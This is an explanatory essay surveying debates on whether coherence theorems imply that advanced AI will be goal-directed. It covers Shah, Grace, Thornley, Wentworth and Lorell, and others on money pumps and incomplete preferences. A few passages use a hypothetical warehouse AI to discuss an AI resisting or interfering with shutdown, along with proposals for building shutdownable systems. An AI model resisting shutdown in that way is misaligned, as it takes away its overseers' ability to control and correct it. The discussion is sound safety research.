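This is a convincing objection to anyone who hopes to deduce an AI's behaviour from the axioms alone. It is a much weaker objection to Yudkowsky's expectation about what powerful agents will be like. If a delivery company's robot spent 150 dollars driving in a circle with no parcels, its engineers would fix it without asking whether it preferred histories in which it drives in circles. To predict that, we need to know something about the company, but we don't need a theorem about snapshots.

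Ronny Fernandez proposed a different fix in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that every behaviour fits some utility function, but would call a system goal-directed only if treating it as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. A short program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and selects the ones that happen would be far longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed. A chess program is goal-directed, at least for most of us, because we can predict it better by asking how we would try to win than by working through its code on paper.

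The idea is close to the calculation that Orseau and colleagues had used to tell agents from devices, and it gives "goal-directed" some content. Fernandez thought most systems that meet his standard would seek computing power and try to survive. He also thought most systems more intelligent than humans would meet it, but left the argument for that to another post.

Shah replied that this proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and several of his relatives talk about theirs that way, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The example is an objection to the version of the definition that depends on what the observer knows. It is a weaker objection to the version about the shortest program, since his relatives' ignorance doesn't lengthen the shortest mechanical description of a laptop. Another commenter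 raised a difficulty for both versions. To find out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it would behave, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

### Coherent behaviour and conflicted preferences

Grace first objects to the move from step 1 to step 2. Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, whereas people worried about AI want to know what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it might still make some behaviours much likelier than others. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can both produce any sequence of ten tosses, but ten heads in a row are more than 350 times as likely with the biased coin.

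Shah could answer that coherence differs from the bias of a coin because, if every possible agent already counts as coherent, nothing pushes any of them in one direction. Grace therefore needs to show that some agents are incoherent even though an observer could find a coherent explanation for everything they do.

Grace supposes that the twitching robot, which she calls Alex, has real preferences and beliefs. Perhaps it twitches because several urges keep interrupting each other. An observer can still write down a utility function that the twitching maximises, but this function has nothing to do with what is going on inside Alex. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, it will, and its behaviour will then change. In her view, coherence constrains the combination of an agent's behaviour, preferences and beliefs, not the behaviour by itself.

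Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It offers to pay 5 dollars a week, then agrees to upgrade to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for less than the original 5 would have bought.

These purchases would make sense if the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of them, enjoyed talking to the gym's sales program, or liked agreeing to things. But suppose it wants its owner to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and to keep the money. Then it has treated morning classes as worth at least 2 dollars when buying them and at most 1 dollar when giving them up. It gives away money it would rather keep and gets nothing in return, so it has a reason to change. Any similar preference held by its owner or makers is also a reason for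 it to change.

Grace uses an example of two parked cars to argue that a machine could contain something that deserves the name "preferences", separate from what it does. The couple in one car are sitting in the driveway because they like it there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are behaving identically for now, but they differ in a way that makes us expect only the second to drive off eventually. She thinks the same can be true of the mechanisms inside a single agent, and notes that people often find their own preferences in conflict and try to resolve them.

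Grace's example of the cars shows that a system can have internal conflicts that don't appear in its present behaviour, but the parts of a typical AI system may be harder to identify than two people with holiday plans. Ngo later objected to her argument on those grounds.

### How the pressure could act

Coherence arguments can't reach into a machine and tidy it up. Grace identifies three routes by which the incentives they describe might change what systems are like:

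- an agent may have reasons to reform its own conflicting preferences;
- whatever produces the agent, such as a designer or a process that selects for success, may have reasons to make it more coherent;
- coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

Nobody involved needs to know decision theory. The gym's customers, for example, can abandon a wasteful assistant without having heard of a money pump. Grace works out only the self-correction route in detail. She expects the others to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through.

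Self-correction is also the most demanding of the three. AI Impacts points out that even an agent that can notice the conflict and change its preferences may not bother unless the likely losses are large enough to be worth its attention. The agent also has to draw the right lesson, since one that loses money through a series of swaps, each of which it liked, might conclude that losing money in this way is good. Grace says it isn't clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform, by its own lights, but she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

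Pressure from the makers can affect even agents whose preferences don't conflict. Suppose an AI values red balls at 15 dollars on Tuesdays and less on other days. This is strange but not incoherent, so the AI has no reason of its own to change. But if you wouldn't pay 13 dollars for a red ball and your AI buys you one for 15 because it's Tuesday, the two of you together have done worse than you could have, and you have a reason to reform it. Calling this pressure towards coherence is a little misleading, since the AI is under pressure to want what its owner wants.

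### Whether reform makes a system more goal-directed

Even if some agents do become more coherent, the result could be harmless, because the perfectly coherent agents include the contented twitcher and everything else that Shah's construction covers. Grace needs a reason to think that becoming more coherent usually doesn't lead to such harmless behaviour. She offers several hypotheses that she considers plausible but has not investigated properly.

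Grace expects an agent that becomes coherent to resemble its old self, with less internal conflict. Suppose a creature is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. A trader could sell it one for fifteen and buy it back for ten, leaving it five blue balls poorer. The creature could most easily fix this by settling on a single price, such as twelve. It could also become coherent by developing an overwhelming desire to ride a dolphin, or to make one particular sequence of purchases, but there is no reason why trouble over the price of balls would lead to either.

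She also expects a more coherent agent to waste less effort. If two people who want to go to different places keep taking the wheel from each other, the car won't get as far in any direction as it would if either drove alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives may spend one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business. Such waste limits goal-directedness in Shah's sense, so removing it should make an agent more goal-directed.

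Grace thinks that becoming more coherent will usually make an individual agent more goal-directed in Shah's sense, and won't just raise the average while making many agents less goal-directed. The creature that values each red ball at exactly twelve blue ones pursues balls much as it did before, only more efficiently. If it had switched to wanting dolphins in a world with plenty of balls and no dolphins, it might have become far less goal-directed despite being more coherent.

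Finally, Grace thinks reform will rarely produce an agent like Shah's twitcher, though somebody could build one on purpose. AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and reform would probably make them pursue those things more shrewdly and consistently.

Grace's hypotheses are a good answer to the view that coherence is as likely to produce twitching as anything else. But she also expects agents to resemble their earlier versions after becoming more coherent, which limits how much we should fear the result. If the warehouse system begins with a modest interest in full shelves and a strong aversion to breaking the law, a less conflicted version should have both. To conclude that it would fight off anyone who tried to switch it off, we would need to know that its interest in full shelves would override that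 aversion whenever the two conflicted, and her argument doesn't show this. Grace claims only that coherence pressure favours goal-directedness in Shah's sense, and so points "at least weakly toward risk".

Grace is equally cautious about how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that no single utility function can explain. She doesn't think this settles much about AI, because computers sometimes do quickly what took people a very long time, and machines may be easier to reform than people. Humans may also have faced pressure against coherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

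An agent might also escape the pressure without becoming coherent. If the gym assistant learned to refuse off-peak discounts, its owner would stop losing money at the gym, but the assistant could still weigh money inconsistently everywhere else. How much more it changed would depend on how often the remaining inconsistencies caused losses.

### From no goals to weak goals

In a comment under Grace's essay, Shah told her that she had misunderstood the view he was arguing against. He thinks her argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that those things are probably fairly simple. But then we have assumed goal-directedness from the start and are only working out its consequences. His point was that nobody can deduce from the principles of rationality that a superintelligent system must care about anything.

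He thought that such systems probably would care about things, but he found this much less obvious than other people did and expected it to depend on how the systems were built. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that couldn't accurately be described as caring about anything, and he thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. GPT-3 is a weaker example now that developers train language models to carry out long tasks, but his general point doesn't depend on it.

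Grace distinguished two senses of having goals. A system "weakly has goals" if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It "strongly has goals" if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which makes it roughly what this report calls a coherent optimiser. The argument for danger then has two stages. The first goes from intelligence to weak goals, and the second from weak goals to strong goals, because anything with weak goals has a reason to reform itself into something with strong ones.

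Shah said this was basically right. He had been arguing against the stage from intelligence to weak goals, which he thought was relatively poorly supported and certainly didn't follow from mathematics alone, while Grace had been defending the stage from weak goals to strong ones. He accepted that this later stage made sense, and like her he didn't know how strong the effect was. She pictured a force pulling systems along a gradient towards greater goal-directedness. The force probably doesn't exist where there are no goals at all, but it might become substantial as soon as a system has any, or stay weak until the system is already close to being a maximiser. Shah agreed with that description, and when she wrote up the position for AI Impacts, he said it looked good to him.

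The two stages call for different evidence. Examples of AI systems with no drive towards anything bear on the stage Shah attacked, and measuring coherence pressure could not save that stage. The warehouse system already tries to keep the shelves full, so it is past that stage, and Ana and Ben's disagreement about it is entirely about the stage Grace defended.

### Ngo's doubt about the concept

Ngo, in the same comments, was less satisfied. He thought the argument needed an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser, rather than better reasoning about probabilities, and that nobody had such an account. Grace had said that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences, but in a footnote she suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this again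 defined preferences by behaviour, and so was open to Shah's original objection. His complaint about the claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become a maximiser was that he didn't know what it meant, not that it was false.

He compared utility to the health points in a video game, which a character loses when injured and dies without. We could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always better in a certain class of games. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so we must have something like health points. But we would learn little about human health from the theorems.

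Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI risk, liked the analogy but drew a different lesson. He imagined someone proving that the best way to decide which patients to treat first was to give each person a number of health points, and that a bullet in the thigh took about five points from anyone. He thought this would be a major advance in medicine, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it could be useful for deciding whom to treat. But he would worry if someone tried to design an artificial liver by giving it as many health points as possible, because the concept doesn't explain anything about cells or metabolism. He thought that people who use utilities to reason about how to design advanced AI are making a similar mistake, and should talk about concepts, instincts and desires instead.

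Adam Shimi, another participant, hoped to answer the objection by allowing only utility functions that fit some assumptions about how a system thinks. Ngo reminded him that AI researchers in an earlier era had tried to match internal concepts with mathematical formalisms and had failed badly, though he called the comparison loose.

Ngo is right that Grace had no precise account of preferences, but it isn't clear that every prediction needs one. We can ask whether the gym assistant, after another year of training, will still pay 6 dollars for less than it could have had for 5, and anyone can check the answer from the bills. It is harder to generalise from gym memberships to the assistant's goals as a whole and predict what it will do with an opportunity it has never had. For that we need to know which features of its inner workings will carry over, and we can't learn this from the word "preferences".

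### What was verbal in the exchange

The Issawiki page *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* lists several questions that people discussed together in the debate of 2018 to 2020. They include what point Yudkowsky had been trying to make, whether utility maximisers are goal-directed, and whether the first AI systems with general intelligence will be goal-directed. People answering different questions can easily seem to contradict each other.

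Grace later explained that she had taken "goal-directed" to describe systems that strongly have goals. So when Shah said that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour, she thought he was denying that weak goals tend to become strong ones. The word "imply" also caused confusion. Shah used it in the mathematical sense, for what must follow, but in ordinary speech it often means that something becomes more likely. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested replacing it with "entail".

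Once Shah and Grace replaced "goal-directed" with "weakly has goals" and "strongly has goals", they found no remaining disagreement about coherence pressure. By Chalmers's test, that part of their dispute was verbal. Grace's original reason for thinking it was more than verbal does identify a real difference between people who infer danger from intelligence alone and people who don't. But she wasn't making that inference, and Shah wasn't denying that coherence pressure exists.

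They still had not answered whether intelligence comes with even weak goals, or resolved Ngo's doubt about what a preference is. They also left open how strong the pressure is, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about.

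## What the coherence theorems prove, and what their critics deny

Shah granted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's preferences would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Elliott Thornley doubts this, and his doubt also matters for Grace's argument, which relies on there being a reason to reform an agent that violates the axioms. If an agent can violate one of them forever without losing anything, nobody has that reason to reform it.

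### The four conditions

The best-known theorem here comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley lists its four conditions, which in plainer words are these:

- completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them;
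- transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both gambles give the same thing, Z, if the chance doesn't come off;
- continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

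The theorem is that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four.

The usual proof constructs the utility function. Suppose a traveller's best option is a week in Rome and her worst is a week at home, and give these utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of a week in Leeds, we offer her a choice between Leeds for certain and a gamble that gives her Rome with some probability and home otherwise. She takes the gamble if the chance of Rome is 99 per cent, but takes Leeds if it is 1 per cent. If she meets the conditions, she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 40 per cent, Leeds has a utility of 0.4. By independence, we can then replace Leeds in any lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Rome and home otherwise. A coin toss between Leeds and home is therefore equivalent to a 20 per cent chance of Rome,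 which matches its expected utility of 0.2.

But suppose the traveller takes the gamble at any probability above 60 per cent, refuses it at any below 20 per cent, and in between has no preference but isn't indifferent either. Then we can't assign Leeds a single number, so the construction fails.

The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. It gives the conditions under which a description applies, much as a four-sided figure is a square if and only if it has equal sides and right angles. It doesn't show that an agent that fails the conditions is worse off.

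### Thornley's argument, premise by premise

People who cite such theorems in arguments about AI usually want something stronger. Thornley reconstructs their reasoning like this:

1. There are theorems which show that any agent we cannot represent as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as expected-utility maximisers.

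He rejects the first premise. He uses "coherence theorem" to mean exactly the kind of theorem that premise describes, and he looks for one among the results that AI safety writers have cited.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if it meets the four conditions | It contains nothing about dominated strategies |
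| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar equivalences; Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, and contains nothing about losses |
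| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects expected utility with dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the conditions that the argument was meant to establish. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid vulnerabilities. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked completeness.

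Money pumps might still fill the gap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to show that rationality requires all four conditions. He thinks he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

Thornley argues that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses that may be false. He also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness. They therefore don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences unless a separate money pump first forces it to complete them.

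### An egg, an album and a dollar

Completeness requires that an agent with no preference between two options be indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent can also lack a preference because it has what he calls a preferential gap. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make her prefer it. But if she has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg. An agent with such a gap will still choose something when it has to, so picking X on some days and Y on others doesn't prove that it is indifferent between them.

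Philosophers call the reasoning behind this example the small improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that it is one of three related arguments and work out exactly which conditions of rationality each requires to reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and may do so only if the agent's preferences are complete after all.

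A trader could try to take advantage of the gap. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent might accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent might accept again. It would then have the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

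An agent with cyclic preferences prefers to make each trade in the cycle, but this agent could refuse either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A-plus for the album, the agent would refuse the plain egg because it likes the egg less than A-plus. It would keep the album, which it doesn't like any less than A-plus.

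Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict how it will respond to them. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left the agent with Z, which it likes even less than Y. But by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, so it would have taken X.

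Gustafsson replies that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. When the agent holds the album and the trader offers the plain egg, the extra dollar is already gone, so accepting can't be irrational. Since the two trades together are irrational, the mistake must have been giving up A-plus. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent must keep A-plus whenever the alternative is a later choice between A and B, and he uses this requirement to build a money pump in which every step is compulsory.

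Thornley answers that this may or may not be right about rationality, but forecasting what capable AI systems will do requires assuming that they will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, even though they have good reason to remember those options.

### What the agent knows about the trades

Yudkowsky objected in the comments under Thornley's post that a strategy can also be dominated because it passes up free money. Suppose the agent starts with the plain egg. The trader offers the album for it and, if the agent accepts, will then offer the egg and a dollar for the album. An agent that trades only for things it prefers will refuse the album and never get the dollar. Thornley uses this case against another writer's rule, but his own rule, taken literally, doesn't seem to help either, because at the first trade the agent hasn't yet turned anything down.

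The problem is fairly easy to fix if the agent knows which trades it will be offered. It can compare whole plans before it starts, see that it prefers the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, and rule out making no trades. It can do this without having a preference between the album and the egg with a dollar.

The rule can do harm if the agent doesn't know what is coming. Suppose you turn down 10 dollars in favour of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers you 9 dollars for the ticket as a souvenir. Under the rule as first stated, you must refuse, because 9 dollars is worse than the 10 you turned down. A commenter raised a problem of this sort, and Thornley amended the rule so that it applies only when no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

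He also notes that an agent with complete preferences can still be surprised when its beliefs are wrong. It might turn down A because it expects a choice between something slightly worse than A and something slightly better, and then find that the better option isn't there.

Ignorance about future trades is a bigger difficulty with transitivity. Another commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it sometimes takes C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it has paid two pence for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw these trades would take A at the start. But Thornley said he had become less convinced that we should assume such foresight when predicting AI systems' behavior, and that without it this money pump seems to work.

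Even with foresight, the agent behaves strangely. It would pay a penny for A at the start to avoid C and the trades that come with it. But if C came with no further trades, it might well take C even when A was free. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but maintained that it isn't a dominated strategy. Avoiding dominated strategies is therefore a weaker standard than never acting foolishly, and a developer might fix violations of both.

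### Whether the agent's preferences are still incomplete

An agent that follows Thornley's rule acts more and more as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it has no preference between the album and the egg plus any sum up to 100 dollars. If it turns down the egg plus 50 dollars, it will from then on refuse the egg plus 49 dollars or less, as it would if it preferred the album. It could still accept or refuse the egg plus 60 dollars, but each refusal narrows the range of sums where it could go either way. Thornley accepts that after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

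Until that happens, the gap visibly affects the agent's trades. Two copies of the agent could each hold an album. One gave up A-plus, the egg with a dollar, to get it, so it refuses the plain egg. The other found its album in an attic and may accept the egg. If it does, no single utility function over eggs, albums and dollars can explain both copies' swaps. The first copy's swap implies that the album is worth at least as much as the egg with a dollar, while the second copy's implies that the plain egg is worth at least as much as the album.

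An observer could avoid this by treating "the egg, after turning down the egg with a dollar" as a separate item, as in Shah's construction. One commenter insisted that nothing more is needed, because agents in decision theory are black boxes and all that matters is whether some utility function fits what they do.

Thornley replied that coherence arguments are supposed to predict behaviour and that, as with Ngo's traveller, we can't use them to predict anything until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. Once we do, we can observe gaps in those preferences from the outside too. This answers the commenter, because redescribing the items preserves completeness only by giving up the prediction.

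The gap could also matter in practice. Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people switch them off. Suppose the warehouse system is indifferent between being switched off on Wednesday and running until Friday. If the shelves would be slightly fuller on Friday, it will prefer to keep running, which gives it some reason to interfere with the switch. If it instead has a gap between the two options, slightly fuller shelves won't create that preference.

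### The quarrel about the title

Much of the discussion of Thornley's post was about its title. Oliver Habryka thought the title "straightforwardly wrong", since the results in the table are real theorems and are relevant to whether agents are coherent. He compared it to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". The best-known such theorem, Arrow's, shows that no method of combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Such a post could point out that those conditions don't always hold and then accuse everyone who had ever mentioned the theorems of a mistake. Habryka thought people who study voting would be justifiably annoyed.

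Another commenter thought the comparison partly supported Thornley. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they find acceptable. The commenter argued that if people had concluded from the theorem that every electoral system must be highly defective, they ought to be told about approval voting. Habryka agreed that the voting theorems have holes, and said he had chosen the example for that reason. He objected to pointing out the holes by saying that the theorems don't exist.

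Subscripts help separate two senses of "coherence theorem." A coherence theorem₁ is any theorem which proves that an agent that follows certain principles of choice will have some property. A coherence theorem₂ is one that would make the first premise of the argument true. Habryka and Thornley agree that there are plenty of coherence theorems₁, and Habryka didn't produce a coherence theorem₂. Their disagreement about the title was therefore mostly about how to use the term.

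Yudkowsky tried to produce a coherence theorem. He proposed to establish transitivity with the usual money pump against cyclic preferences. To establish completeness, he proposed that the trader swap items the agent finds incomparable in whichever direction completes a money pump, since the agent has no preference against the swap. He would then apply the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that ruling out cycles isn't enough to establish transitivity, and that an agent can decline the trader's swaps by following Thornley's rule.

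With the labels in place, Habryka and Thornley still disagreed about completeness. Habryka thought it was reasonable to expect, and wanted a concrete example of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacked it and didn't seem very dumb. Other commenters suggested a system that would need too many resources to rank every pair of options, one that has learned human values, including their gaps, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations.

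Habryka also thought it trivially easy to imagine a very powerful AI that meets all the theorems' conditions except on one tiny matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, no utility function would represent its preferences, but the AI would be hardly any safer as a result. This is true, but Thornley points out that an agent can have arbitrarily many gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite unlike a utility maximiser.

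### The search for a theorem that would do the job

After this exchange, another member of the forum tried to state the missing theorem precisely and find out whether it was true. *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) considers a player who makes a series of choices without knowing some fact about the world. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever that fact is, and better in at least one case. The conjecture is that any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated.

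It is false. Suppose the hidden fact is a whole number, and the player can either refuse to play and get nothing, or pick a number. They lose if they pick the hidden number and win otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player might pick could be the hidden one, in which case refusing is better.

But nobody who maximises expected utility would refuse. Let W be the utility of winning, L the amount of utility lost by losing, and p the probability that the player's number is the hidden one. Then:

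expected utility of playing = (1 − p) × W − p × L

This is above zero whenever p is less than W ÷ (W + L). If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, p has to be below about one in a million. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the player believes, some numbers have a probability below that threshold, and the player should pick one of them.

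The counterexample needs an infinite range of possibilities, so its relevance to real machines is limited. The post notes that the complete class theorem gives the desired result for games in which only the first turn matters. Those games presumably exclude a single choice among infinitely many numbers, since the counterexample amounts to that. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds when the number of turns has a fixed limit.

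A commenter thought the test was too easy to pass, because refusing every bet is undominated as long as every bet can go wrong, however good the odds. The reply was that "good odds" can't be part of the test, because the theorem is supposed to show that an agent must reason in terms of odds.

A commenter, possibly the same one, expected undominated strategies to come closer to utility maximisation as the world became more complicated, provided the agent's preferences stayed fairly simple. Without that proviso, an agent can always defend a bad result as incomparable with the alternatives. For example, someone who turns down the first suitor, and then every later one for being worse, ends up alone, but their strategy isn't dominated if they have no preference between being alone and any of the marriages. The commenter's prediction is a plausible guess, but nobody in the discussion found a way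 to measure complexity that would let them prove it.

### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

Even if there were a perfect money pump for each condition, the argument's second premise would still need a defense. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of that premise by asking whether AI systems about as capable as people would be exploitable, meaning open to a money pump.

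Bales puts less weight than Thornley on incomplete preferences. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how AI would behave, though he doesn't argue the point. He instead challenges the continuity condition. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or smaller still. That may be unwise, but the penny buys a little safety, so the agent hasn't accepted a guaranteed loss.

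Like Grace, Bales expects developers' work and the selection of the best systems to make AI less exploitable, but he doubts that they will make it completely immune.

He notes that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle. Yet companies don't abandon voting, presumably because people rarely manage to exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

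The benefits of immunity may be modest for an AI too. It may never meet a trader who could exploit it. Anyone who wants to take advantage of it could instead lie to it or threaten it, which works just as well on an agent with consistent preferences.

Making preferences consistent also has disadvantages. It takes effort that could go into, say, a better understanding of the stock market. Even approximating expected-utility maximisation uses computing power. And if an AI with a preference cycle builds a more consistent successor, it has to leave one of its own preferences out of the successor. If it prefers C to A, but the successor prefers A to C, the successor will give up resources to get something its maker likes less.

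Bales ends up with the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations it is likely to meet and where that risk is serious. If the warehouse system paid to swap one brand of shelving for another and back again, its suppliers and owner would soon notice, but nobody may ever find out how it ranks options it is never offered.

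### Whether the gaps would close

Thornley's argument shows at most that an agent can get by with incomplete preferences, but the agent might still do better with complete ones. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that it would, and that such an agent will therefore tend to complete its preferences. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view and credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with changing his mind.

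Their example is two people who have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they rank the options in between differently.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Two people share a pizza. When someone offers them a different one, they accept only if both prefer it. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. Their preferences have the same structure as the A-plus case, with pepperoni as A-plus, mushroom as A and anchovy as B.

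John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes prevent them from getting there by way of anchovy, because John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up one veto. Suppose this produces six extra swaps from mushroom to anchovy and six from anchovy to pepperoni over 100 evenings. John and David then get anchovy as often as before, but they get six more pepperoni pizzas and six fewer mushroom ones, so both are better off.

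If there were 18 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and only six to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose under this contract, because he would gain 2 units of utility six times and lose 1 unit 18 times. So the contract should be partly random, with David giving up his veto only a third of the time. The two kinds of swap then balance again, and each of them gains 6 units on average. Once they have signed the contract and drawn the random numbers, the pair has a ranking without the old gaps.

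Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. They argue that such an agent has a reason to commit itself to a more complete ranking, or to modify itself to have one, so only preferences that a utility function can represent would be stable. They conclude that Thornley's proposal about switching AI off won't work unless somebody finds a way round their argument.

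They call the argument intuitive, not fully rigorous, and list several weak points. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd, though it might describe a system whose designer does the thinking ahead. John and David also have to agree on which offers are likely, and if a pizza's value depends on what they could later swap it for, the contract has to change as they learn more.

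Thornley replied in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only agents that follow what he calls a "myopic veto rule", refusing every trade that any part of them dislikes. Such agents will pursue dominated strategies, but an agent with incomplete preferences can choose differently. If John and David knew that an offer of anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could accept both without a contract and still have no preference between anchovy and mushroom.

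That reply is fair when the offers are known in advance. When they come at random, as in the pizza example, John and David need a policy about what to accept, and the good policies look very much like a compromise between their two utility functions. A commenter under Thornley's post made a related conjecture: an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before a game and followed it throughout. Thornley thought this sounded right and roughly matched a known theorem.

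If so, whether we could detect an agent's gaps depends on how long a game lasts. If the agent picks afresh for each game, we could detect them by comparing games. If it treats its whole working life as a single game, it picks only once, and after that we couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary maximiser.

Both sides can therefore accept every theorem in the table and still make different predictions about how machines will behave. Suppose a company builds the warehouse system with a preferential gap between shutting down on Wednesday and running until Friday, and leaves it to trade with suppliers for several years. Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests that the system, or whoever maintains it, will benefit from closing such gaps, and that eventually slightly fuller shelves will be enough to make it prefer one option to the other. Thornley thinks that a capable system can keep the gap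 without being worse off, in which case the promise of fuller shelves should influence it no more than it did on the first day.

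## Whether training and competition make systems more coherent

If the gap in the warehouse system's preferences closes, the most likely causes are the developers who train the system and the customers who choose between it and its rivals, leaving aside anything the system might do to itself.

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a system to carry out tasks. The system attempts the same kind of task many times, and a person or an automatic scorer gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely.

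Training can remove a preference cycle that nobody knew about. Suppose that on some simulated days the warehouse system swaps one brand of shelving for another and then swaps back, which costs it 2 dollars. If its reward is the day's profit, those days score 2 dollars lower on average, so training should make the swaps rarer.

But a 2-dollar loss is hard to detect. Suppose daily profits have a standard deviation of 500 dollars because of the weather and the price of fuel. It would take about 125,000 days with the swaps, and as many without, before the difference in average profit was as large as its standard error. For a mistake that cost 200 dollars, 13 days of each would be enough. So training removes inconsistencies that lose a lot of money much sooner than those that lose a little, and it doesn't tend to remove those that don't reduce the reward. If the reward depends on full shelves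 and not on money, the system can go on swapping brands indefinitely.

### Consistency within tasks and between them

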